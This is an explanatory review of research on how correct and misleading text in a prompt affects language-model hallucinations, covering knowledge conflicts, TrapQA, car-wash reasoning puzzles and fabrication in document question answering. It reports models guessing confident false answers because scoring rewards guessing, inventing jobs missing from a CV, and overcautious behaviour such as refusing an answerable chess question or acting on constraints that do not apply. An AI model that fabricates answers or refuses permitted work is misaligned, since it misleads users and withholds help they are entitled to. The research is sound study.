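# How correct and misleading facts in the prompt affect language-model hallucinations

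## Stored knowledge, supplied text and how their effects are measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Its answer to a factual question can draw on two sources, stored knowledge and supplied text. Stored knowledge is what training left in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Supplied text is any passage, profile, document or example included in the prompt with the question. Research papers usually call the first parametric knowledge and the second context.

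A language model's stored knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, so many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. Developers hope that correct facts in the prompt will prevent hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported answers. But the search can also retrieve misleading text, such as an outdated web page, a forged document, or an accurate article about a different person with the same name. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where supplied text and stored knowledge give different answers. In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) concluded that how and when models use or ignore supplied text is still poorly understood.

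### One question asked four ways

Most experiments on the subject put the same question to a model under several conditions and compare the answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example "Who directed *The Dark Knight*?", to which the correct answer is Christopher Nolan. In the first condition, called closed-book, the model has no supplied text or search tool and must rely on its stored knowledge. In the second, the prompt also contains correct text, such as an encyclopedia entry that names Nolan. In the third, the prompt instead contains misleading text that points to a wrong answer, such as Tim Burton. In the fourth, the prompt contains both passages, and the model has to choose between them.

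Misleading text can be false or true. If the question is who directed *The Dark Knight*, the statement "Tim Burton directed *The Dark Knight*" is false. "Tim Burton directed *Batman*" is true of the 1989 film, but a careless reader could still take the wrong name from it. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote a false passage and a true but misleading one for every question, both pointing to the same wrong answer. They also ran the two-passage condition in both orders, in case the first passage has more influence.

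The closed-book run is the baseline for the others. Without it, an experimenter who sees the answer "Tim Burton" cannot tell whether the passage changed the model's answer or the model never had the right one. A run with an unhelpful passage is also useful for comparison, because irrelevant text can itself cause errors. *Three Regimes* cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and co-authors in which six models received a passage unrelated to the question, and in over 60% of cases no longer gave an answer they had given correctly without it. Some errors that appear to come from a passage's false claim may therefore be due to distraction. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) includes a passage that lacks the answer, along with a true one and a false one.

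### Two senses of hallucination

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factual hallucination, where an answer departs from established knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, where it is inconsistent with the supplied text. The faithfulness sense is older. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where researchers used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then extended the term to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. The factual sense became common later, as models grew more capable and people began to ask them questions without supplying a document.

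The two senses agree when the text in the prompt is correct, because the faithful answer is also the true one, but they differ when the text is false.

| Text in the prompt | Answer "Christopher Nolan" | Answer "Tim Burton" |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | True | Factual error |
| Correct: Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* | True and faithful | Factual error and unfaithful |
| Misleading and false: Burton directed *The Dark Knight* | True but unfaithful | Faithful but a factual error |
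| Misleading but true: Burton directed *Batman* (1989) | True, though the text does not support it | Factual error and unfaithful |
| Correct and false together | True; one passage supports it | Factual error; one passage supports it |

Given only the false passage, a model that replies with a single name must fail at least one of the two standards. It can avoid this by reporting the disagreement, but many tests accept only a short answer or a letter. The passage about *Batman* doesn't create this dilemma. Read strictly, it supports no answer about *The Dark Knight*, so "Tim Burton" fails both standards.

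Researchers can therefore disagree over whether an answer is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. They suggest that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher who studies general question answering might not. They argue that every test should define what counts as true and which source prevails when sources conflict. Published tests differ on this. One task in *FaithEval* gives the model a point for following a false passage, whereas Lai and Huang count the same behaviour as an error. A model that behaves the same way on both tests could rank near the top of one and near the bottom of the other.

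Two models can also be about equally good at staying within a supplied document even if one stores far fewer of the facts that people ask about. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored Google's models and their competitors on long answers grounded in a supplied document and on closed-book factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9% and 69.0% with a document, but 30.7% and 76.4% on the closed-book questions. The two tests are not equally hard, so comparing models on the same test is more informative than comparing one model's two scores.

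### Why models guess when they lack a fact

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) explains why language models often invent an answer instead of saying that they don't know. Part of the cause is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Birthdays follow no general pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has barely seen. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, because those appear often in the training data.

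Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when unsure, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. They tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it gave more than three times as many false answers.

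Correct text in the prompt can supply a fact that the model has not stored, but it may help less with errors that have other causes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found many cases where a model answered a question wrongly but stated each relevant fact correctly when asked about it alone.

### Adoption, resistance and abstention

To measure what misleading text does, the natural place to look is the set of questions that a model answers correctly closed-book. The adoption rate is the share of those questions on which it switches to the wrong answer that the text supports:

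adoption rate = switches to the text's wrong answer ÷ questions answered correctly closed-book

Wang and colleagues call this the lure rate. Resistance means keeping the correct answer despite the text. Abstention, where the model declines to answer, is counted separately, and the few remaining answers are wrong in some unrelated way.

The fall in accuracy is easier to report than the share of known answers a model gives up, but it is a poor substitute. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly closed-book and adopts the false answer on 30% of those, so its accuracy falls 18 points to 42. A second model knows only 10 of the answers and loses all 10. Judged by the fall in accuracy, the second model looks nearly twice as robust, although it adopted the false answer every time it knew the correct one. This is a floor effect, because accuracy cannot drop below zero and a model that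 starts near zero can lose only a few points. Real models do differ in their starting accuracy. The six that Wang and colleagues tested knew between 388 and 512 of 959 answers. In the part of *FutureBench* that covers events from before the models' training data ended, the range was 749 to 1,422 of 1,825.

Averaging over known and unknown questions can also understate a prompt's effect on the known ones, because models may already adopt most of the false answers on the unknown ones. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that told models to check whether a passage was trustworthy and, if it was, to answer from it. For DeepSeek-V3, this raised the adoption of false answers by 6.9 percentage points overall. The rise was 16.4 points on questions the model could answer by itself and 0.3 points on the rest, where it already gave the planted answer 91.6% of the time and had little room to go higher. Adopting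 a false answer also means something different in the two groups. When a model has no answer of its own, taking the one in the passage is not a failure to resist it, because the model has no knowledge to set against it.

Whether a model counts as knowing a fact depends partly on how strictly it is tested. A single correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be luck. When Wang and colleagues retested a sample of their questions and required the right choice under three different orders of the options, only about 62% of the supposedly known answers passed. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test when selecting its questions. It kept a question only if each of its five models answered it correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of 142. All the models then face the same questions, which makes the comparison fair, but the remaining facts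 are ones the models know reliably. Their resistance to misleading text could well be lower on facts they know less reliably.

Abstentions should be reported separately because a drop in adoption does not always mean more correct answers. Lai and Huang's checking prompt made Claude 3.7 Sonnet stop adopting the false answer on 247 questions about events too recent for its training data. It declined to answer 243 of them and answered four correctly. Declining was reasonable because the model's stored knowledge rarely included the correct answer. But the prompt also made it decline when the passage was correct, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

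None of these rates measures whether the model mentions that its sources disagree. In the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. Adoption rates also do not measure how often people will encounter misleading text in practice, because experimenters put it in the prompt on purpose. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in passages that real searches retrieve.

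### A yardstick for weighing text against knowledge

A model that reads a false passage usually has no way to check it, and it would be odd to demand that the passage have no effect. Probability theory offers an ideal for how large the effect should be. In its simplest form, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two answers before the model reads the passage, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The strength of the evidence is how much more likely such a passage would be if the answer it gives were true than if the other answer were true.

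Suppose a question has only two candidate answers, and a passage shifts the odds tenfold toward the false one. A model that gives the true answer a 95% probability starts with odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. The passage cuts these to 1.9 to 1, or about 66%, so the model keeps the true answer. A model that starts at 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.15 to 1, or about 13%, so it switches to the false answer. A closed-book test would count both models as knowing the fact, because both answer correctly without the passage. With this passage, a model keeps the true answer only if it starts with odds above 10 to 1, or a probability above about 91%.

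A source does not have to be very authoritative to provide evidence of 10 to 1. With two possible answers, the source must be right ten times in eleven. With four possible wrong answers, all equally likely when the source errs, a source that is right only 71% of the time gives the same ratio, because a mistaken source would name that particular answer only a quarter of the time. Adopting a false answer can therefore be a sensible response to a source that is usually right, and a high adoption rate does not by itself prove that a model weighs evidence badly.

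Real models depart from the rule in a measurable way. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, recorded the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, then presented a proposed answer and recorded them again. In one example a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. They describe the change with an equation in logarithms:

log posterior odds = *w* × log prior odds + shift from the evidence

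An ideal reasoner gives its own prior a weight *w* of 1. On arithmetic problems, the nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so they discounted their initial beliefs. With a weight of 0.4 and the same 10-to-1 evidence, the model that began 95% sure of the truth would end about 25% sure, compared with 66% under Bayes' rule. Initial confidence still helps, but it protects the model much less. The weights come from proposed answers to arithmetic problems and varied with the model and the subject, so they do not carry over directly to a passage about a film director.

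*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same odds form to prompts made of worked examples. The rule needs a correction there too, because the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. It is best used as a benchmark for comparing how far a model's probabilities moved with how far they should have moved. The rule relates only the probabilities before and after the text, so a network could match it closely without doing anything like the multiplication internally.

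## Choosing between two similar scientists, with and without their profiles

In TrapQA, a July 2026 test, Hu and colleagues found that models got questions wrong even when they could state the relevant facts. The test is also the clearest case of correct text in the prompt removing nearly all errors. In the larger part of the test, a model reads a description and chooses which of two similar scientists it fits. Models chose wrongly on 2.50% to 37.23% of the questions when the prompt named the scientists but didn't include their profiles. When the prompt included both profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors. Hu and colleagues count every wrong choice as a hallucination, so "hallucination" here means a factual error.

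### How the researchers built the questions

Hu and colleagues started with 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages and compiled a profile of each, listing occupation, field, notable work, awards and education. To find scientists who are easy to confuse, they removed the names and ran the profiles through an embedding model, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They then scored every pair:

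similarity score = cosine similarity × *n* ÷ (*n* + 7)

Cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists of numbers align, and *n* is the number of filled-in fields in the sparser profile. The second factor lowers the scores of pairs that look alike only because their profiles are nearly empty. It is 0.3 when *n* is 3 and 0.67 when *n* is 14. The researchers kept the 2,958 highest-scoring pairs out of about 41 million possible pairs.

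For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a short description that broadly fits both scientists and added a fact that rules out one of them. ChatGPT screened the results for faults, and a final proofreading removed 33 questions, leaving 2,925.

One question pairs Edward Witten with Albert Einstein. It describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who delivered the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society. Both men fit that description, but the scientist in question never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is therefore Witten, since Einstein did receive it.

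In the names-only condition, which is closed-book, the model sees the two names in random order and then the question. In the other condition, it sees both profiles first. Einstein's list of awards includes the Nobel Prize in Physics and Witten's does not, so the model can find the answer by checking the two lists. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate Testing Reasoning Against Priors*, the TrapQA project page by Hu, Tong and colleagues, also includes the instructions for the scientist questions. The model must name someone, give a confidence score from 0 to 100 and leave out reasoning steps. It therefore cannot abstain, and it can reason only in a thinking phase before the answer, if it has one.

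### Errors with names only and with profiles

| Model | Thinking | Errors, names only | Errors, both profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 699 (23.90%) | 5 (0.17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 182 (6.22%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 1,089 (37.23%) | 99 (3.38%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 309 (10.56%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 73 (2.50%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 92 (3.15%) | 0 |
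| GPT-5.2 | Low | 344 (11.76%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 300 (10.26%) | 0 |

Over all eight settings, the profiles cut the number of errors in 23,400 answers from 3,088 (13.2%) to 104 (0.4%). DeepSeek without thinking made 99 of those 104. A model that made no errors on the 2,925 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.1% on such questions, assuming they were independent draws.

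More thinking also reduced errors in the names-only condition, but much less reliably than the profiles did. It removed about three-quarters of Claude's errors and most of DeepSeek's, made little difference to GPT-5.2's, and slightly increased Gemini's.

GPT-5.2 also makes errors on questions about subjects other than scientists. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 questions each about athletes, musicians and buildings in the same format, and the model got 7.2%, 9.6% and 17.4% of them wrong, respectively.

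### Missing a fact and failing to use it

The models may have lacked the decisive facts until the profiles supplied them. To test this, Hu and colleagues wrote two yes-or-no questions, or probes, for every item and asked each one closed-book in a separate conversation. For the pair above, one probe is whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the other is whether Witten did. A model that answers both correctly can state all the facts it needs to choose between the two men.

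| Model | Thinking | Both probes correct | Errors when both correct | Errors otherwise | Share of errors with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 76.34% | 18.99% | 39.74% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 86.26% | 2.62% | 28.86% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 59.52% | 34.46% | 41.30% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 79.28% | 6.04% | 27.89% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 97.13% | 2.01% | 19.05% | 78.08% |
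| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 97.74% | 2.59% | 27.27% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 85.54% | 7.91% | 34.52% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 87.04% | 6.25% | 37.20% | 53.00% |

Knowing the facts clearly helps, since every setting made fewer errors when both probes were correct, but it was often not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low thinking answered both probes correctly on 2,233 questions and still chose the wrong scientist on 424 of them, which is 60.66% of its 699 errors. With the profiles, it made only five errors. The profiles therefore corrected at least 419 of the 424 errors Claude made despite answering both probes correctly, and at least 270 of the other 275. Evidently, supplied text can correct errors both when a model doesn't know the facts and when it knows them but fails to use them.

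The probes probably overstate the models' knowledge. A model that has learned only one of the two facts and guesses the other will get both right half the time. Each probe is also a direct question about one person and one prize, whereas in the main question the model has to work out which fact to check.

When a model got only one of the two probes right, it erred more often if it had missed the fact that rules out the wrong candidate than if it had missed the fact about the right candidate. In the Witten question, for example, it would be worse to miss Einstein's Nobel Prize than to credit Witten with one. This held in all eight settings, although the gap ranged from under 2 points for Claude at high thinking to 32 for Gemini at high thinking, where the groups were small. For GPT-5.2 at high thinking, the error rate was 46.03% when the model missed the fact that rules out the wrong candidate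 and 31.78% when it missed the other.

Models can also fail to recall a fact they have stored even when the prompt contains no rival candidate. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could answer questions about it in two wordings and in both directions, for example from a band to the club where it first played and from the club to the band. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but did not know without thinking. The passages in the storage test did not contain the answers, so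 text can help a model recall a fact without stating it.

Well before TrapQA, researchers had seen models fail to combine facts. In 2022, Press and co-authors documented a "compositionality gap", the share of questions on which a model gets each of two steps right but their combination wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found this gap again in newer models. In *AgentCoMa* (2025), each problem combines a commonsense step with a mathematical one. Models solved both steps separately in 80% of cases but the whole problem in only 51%.

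These errors are hard to detect from the model's stated confidence, uncertainty or internal activity. DeepSeek without thinking reported an average confidence of 84.9 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers. Hu and colleagues also tested several error detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty scored 0.53 to 0.58, and those based on its internal activity scored 0.57 to 0.66. A checker that compared both candidates with their profiles after the model had answered scored 0.987. Only the checker had the profiles, so the comparison is uneven, but the result suggests that profiles can also help catch errors after the model has answered.

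### Fame and the shortcut theorem

The models' errors don't seem to come from simply favouring the more famous scientist, such as Einstein over Witten. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the length, views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of questions, but every model setting made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. For Claude at low thinking, the error rate was 17.40% on those questions and 34.19% on the rest.

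Fame may help because models recall facts about famous people more easily, including the fact that rules a candidate out. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of its stored facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Better recall could hide some bias towards famous names. But when a model answered only one probe correctly, so that its answers did not settle the choice, it picked the more famous candidate no more than half the time in any setting.

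Hu and colleagues instead blame narrower associations between a person and an attribute. In another of their questions, the candidates are Enrico Fermi and Einstein, and the decisive fact is that the scientist did not formulate special relativity. Training text links special relativity overwhelmingly with Einstein, so mentioning it suggests his name even though the sentence rules him out. They report on the project page that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant both failed this question.

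They formalise the idea with "keys", which are cues in the prompt, and "tasks", which are the associations that a model retrieves for them. A shortcut is a key and task that occur together more often in training than the correct pair does. Their theorem gives the odds of the wrong answer against the right one as approximately at least

(frequency of shortcut ÷ frequency of correct path) × (confidence of shortcut path ÷ confidence of correct path)

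Here a path's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. If the shortcut is 20 times as frequent as the other path and both are equally confident, the wrong answer gets about 95% of the two answers' combined probability.

The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- Only the two candidates and their two associations matter.
- The rest of the prompt does not change the odds between the candidates or between the associations, so training frequency decides.
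- Each path leads to its own answer, and the shortcut path is at least as confident as the correct one.

The conclusion nearly restates these assumptions. In the odds rule, the second assumption sets the strength of the evidence to 1, so the model keeps its prior odds regardless of the description. Another theorem gives a minimum difference between an ideal model and one that assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the right one. If the model assigns 70% to the wrong answer and 30% to the right one, while the ideal model assigns 100% to the right one, their probabilities differ by at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

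The second assumption cannot hold when the prompt contains the profiles. If it did, the profiles would leave the odds unchanged, and there would have been about as many errors as without them. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail, for example when two cues often appeared together in training and the model has learned which one matters in which context. They also prove a looser version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide each path's weight by up to a factor *B*. The shortcut is then sure to outweigh the correct path only if it is more than *B*² times as frequent, which is more than 100 times when *B* is 10.

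This version is compatible with the profile results, since a profile could be strong evidence with a large *B*. But the theorem doesn't fix *B* in advance, so this version is hard to refute. Hu and colleagues also could not measure the frequencies, because the models' training data is not public. They do not claim that frequency is the only cause of the errors.

### Everyday questions that contain the decisive fact

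The second part of TrapQA gives quite different results. Its 500 questions about everyday choices are modelled on a puzzle that spread online in February 2026. In the puzzle, someone wants to wash their car and has to decide whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

One question is about a shuttle bus awaiting a repair sign-off. The supervisor is at the inspection pad to photograph the bus's front bumper, and the choice is between driving the bus there and walking. In another, an office scans and shreds the papers it receives, but a rebate form asks for the original receipt, so the person should give the office a copy. Both prompts contain the fact that determines the answer, yet the error rates were 3.60% for Gemini, 8.80% for GPT-5.2, 16.20% for Claude and 36.40% for DeepSeek without thinking. At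 least one of the four models failed on 211 of the 500 questions.

DeepSeek without thinking made errors on only 3.38% of the scientist questions when it had the profiles, so a correct fact in the prompt is clearly not enough by itself to cause frequent errors. The everyday questions are probably harder because they require an inference. A profile names the prize in the question, whereas the model has to infer from a planned photograph that the bus must be present. Hu and colleagues also removed everyday questions that made the constraint too explicit, which probably raised the error rate.

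Other experiments also found that models fail to act on facts in the prompt. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), models received the facts they needed for questions about time. They answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 21.8% of cases, and in 88.9% of those they still got the main question wrong. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question twenty times with each of several prompts. The model never answered correctly without help. It was correct 30% of the time when given details such as the car's model and where it was parked, and 85% of the time when made to set out the situation and the task before answering. The exact percentages mean little because they come from a single question, but the difference between the two kinds of help is large.

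Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested newer models on 1,145 impossible requests padded with irrelevant numbers. One example is a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and refused in only 54.8% of cases. For cases where four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the task, and more than 90% of the new responses were correct. This is less surprising because the models had already noticed the problem. The benchmark also favours requests that fooled a model while the benchmark was being built, so its failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

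A correct answer to an everyday question can also mislead, because the model may have chosen to drive out of general caution. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by pairing each question with a version in which the constraint no longer applies. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right choice. The ten models each chose the more demanding option in 12% to 39% of trials where nothing required it, compared with about 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 was right essentially every time the constraint applied, but acted as if it applied in 18% of trials where it did not. Hu and colleagues describe no such pairs for their 500 questions, so some of the correct answers may reflect caution rather than attention to the decisive fact.

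Li and colleagues also added a clause that made the constraint explicit, for example by saying that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Compared with an irrelevant clause of the same length, this clause raised the rate of correct choices by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, which often missed the constraint, but by at most 7 points for the seven models that rarely missed it.

They also measured how much the need to bring the car changes the odds of walking. In seven open models, they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car lowered the odds of walking by a roughly constant factor within each model, at least sevenfold on average, which contradicts the strict form of the shortcut theorem. But six of the seven models preferred walking short distances so strongly that they still recommended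 walking to a car wash 100 metres away.

### Limits of the near-zero result

The scientist questions make it easy for models to use the profiles. Each question has only two options, so a model can answer by ruling one out, and random guessing would be right half the time. The profiles are short, unlike the long documents in which models still make many errors. Both profiles are correct, so the test doesn't measure how models would respond to a false one.

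Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate is hard to interpret. It may have learned more about scientists than the other models, or it may have written questions that match what it learned. Hu and colleagues advise caution in ranking it against the others. The effect of the profiles does not depend on that ranking, because Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 also reached an error rate of zero with them.

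The profiles may also have gaps. If a profile omitted an award, a model given only the names could answer correctly and be marked wrong, while a model given the profiles would follow them and be marked correct. This could exaggerate the benefit of the profiles, but it is unlikely to explain many of the errors that followed two correct probes, because a model that correctly recalled the missing award would also have been marked wrong on a probe.

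Most importantly, the profiles always contain the deciding information, which a real search may not find. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on closed-book trivia and reworded every question they got wrong. For 62% of these questions, at least one rewording produced the right answer, which suggests that the model had the knowledge but did not use it. For another 36%, no rewording worked and the model never expressed doubt, so the fact was probably missing from the model. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the errors they flagged in this second group. They did better on errors that rewording could fix. Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods' success depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact.

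## Answering questions from a supplied document

Most models made almost no errors when the prompt contained short profiles of two scientists. A stack of leases or a medical guideline is much longer, and the model has to find the passage that answers the question, if there is one. Models make errors both when the document contains an answer and when it doesn't, even if every sentence in it is true.

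### Invented web links and academics' CVs

Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023), in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, used web links as a simple sign of hallucination. They put 35 questions to seven OpenAI models, from early relatives of GPT-3 to GPT-4. The questions covered subjects such as France, chess and the solar system, as well as a book by Feldman published too recently to be in the models' training data. Every question ended with a request for sources.

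Without supplied text, the models gave 2,445 links in 1,715 answers, and 1,605 of the links (66%) failed to open. The researchers counted every failed link as a hallucination, although some probably pointed to real pages that had moved or loaded too slowly. For another 1,715 answers, the prompt included a short text, which matched the question in 245 cases and concerned a different subject in the other 1,470. Adding the text cut the number of links to 48, but these were no more reliable, since 36 of them (75%) failed to open.

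When the supplied text didn't match the question, the models mostly replied that the question had nothing to do with the context. This avoids false answers but can also prevent correct ones. When GPT-4 received a text about continents and a question about how the queen moves in chess, it replied that the text gave no information about the queen, though it could almost certainly have answered correctly without the text.

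The researchers also added a numbered tag, such as "(source 3626)", to the end of each sentence in the supplied text. When the text matched the question, 244 of the 245 answers cited at least one tag. Feldman and colleagues report a 99.88% reduction in errors, calculated by comparing the 1,605 broken links with two failures involving tags. But those are different kinds of error, and a genuine tag doesn't show that the tagged sentence supports the answer. When the researchers told models to disregard the text and write a poem about kittens, the models added source tags to its lines.

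In *RAGged Edges* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2024), 56 academics uploaded their CVs and checked what GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about their education, jobs and publications, with and without the CV in the prompt.

| Prompt | Items judged | Accurate | Partly accurate | Hallucinated | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and institution only | 793 | 7.31% | 8.44% | 55.35% | 28.87% |
| With the person's CV | 1,125 | 93.95% | 1.68% | 2.04% | 2.31% |

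Feldman and colleagues call this an 18-fold improvement in accuracy, but their figures show about a 13-fold one. The gain is large partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo had stored so little information about these people.

Of the 168 answers based on a CV, 21 contained errors. In eight of them, the model used the wrong part of the CV. For example, it listed someone's degrees correctly and then added their jobs until it had ten items, apparently because the prompt had asked for "no more than 10". In four others, an unusual layout led to mistakes such as attaching dates to the wrong job. Four more involved CVs with missing or distorted sections. One participant had left the work history empty, and the model invented ten jobs, using details from the person's education and publications to make them believable. The remaining five were mostly unhelpful replies to questions that the CV didn't answer.

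Neither experiment tested text that contradicts what a model has stored. The summary of *RAGged Edges* mentions that such contradictions can mislead a model, but the evidence is an anecdote. In 2023, people at a news-monitoring project found that models translating and summarising reports about a Chinese spy balloon often described the balloon as something more advanced, such as a hypersonic spy plane.

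### Thirty-five models and a set of invented documents

The invented jobs are an example of a model answering a question when the document doesn't contain the answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often this happens in 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models read and wrote 172 billion tokens (words and word fragments) during the experiment.

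The test uses a method called RIKER, which *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes. A program fills a database with invented people, properties and contracts. It then uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations, with the same people appearing across different documents. The models can't have learned these facts in training, so they have to rely on the supplied text. The database also serves as the answer key, so answers can be graded without a human or AI judge.

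Some questions ask for a fact from one document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Others require several documents, such as how many leases a landlord has. A third group asks for information that the documents don't contain. These questions are about either a person or company that appears in none of the documents or a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct answer to them is "unknown" or "not applicable". Roig calls the error rate on this group the fabrication rate. In the headline results, Roig describes it as the rate of invented answers about non-existent entities, but it also includes missing details.

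Roig supplied documents totalling 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000, 96,000 or 150,000 English words). Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. For each model, the table uses the temperature and hardware that gave the lowest fabrication rate.

| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Median rate | Models below 10% |
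|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 25.8% | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 30.1% | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 41.0% | 0 |

Fewer models were tested at the longer lengths because many cannot accept that much text, which makes the last row look somewhat worse than it should. Of the five models that stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens, only Qwen3 Next 80B was tested at the longest length, so a different selection of models might have produced a lower minimum.

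Roig tested 11 models at all three lengths, which allows a fairer comparison. Their median fabrication rate was 23.3% at 32,000 tokens, 22.1% at 128,000 and 41.0% at 200,000, so for a typical model in this group, fabrication increased mainly at the longest length. Individual models differed greatly. Qwen3 Next 80B and GLM 4.6 both had a rate of 7.04% at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 tokens Qwen3 Next 80B reached only 10.25%, while GLM 4.6 reached 69.53%.

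Temperature had comparatively little effect on accuracy. A setting above zero gave less fabrication in 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, although people often choose zero hoping for more factual answers. At the longer lengths, a temperature of zero also made several models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves.

Roig's two papers also show that a small test can easily produce a fabrication rate of zero. In the 2025 paper, GLM 4.5 had a rate of 0.0% at 32,000 tokens, but only about 11 of the test's 110 questions asked for missing information. A model that fabricates on 5% of such questions would get all 11 right more than half the time. The 2026 test had more questions, and the same model had a rate of 1.19% at its best setting. For Qwen3 Next 80B, the larger test gave a lower rate, 7.04% instead of 40.9%.

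### Misreading a fact and inventing one

If a document doesn't mention a pet deposit, a model that makes one up had no correct text to follow. Roig reports separately on questions whose answer is in a single document. An error on these questions means that the model failed to find the fact, misread it or said that it was missing. The table gives both error rates for some of the models at 32,000 tokens, each at the model's best setting for that measure.

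| Model | Errors when the fact is present | Errors when the fact is absent |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 1.79% | 5.06% |
| GLM 4.5 | 2.28% | 1.19% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.78% | 6.35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.27% | 28.08% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.92% | 26.51% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 8.53% | 3.37% |
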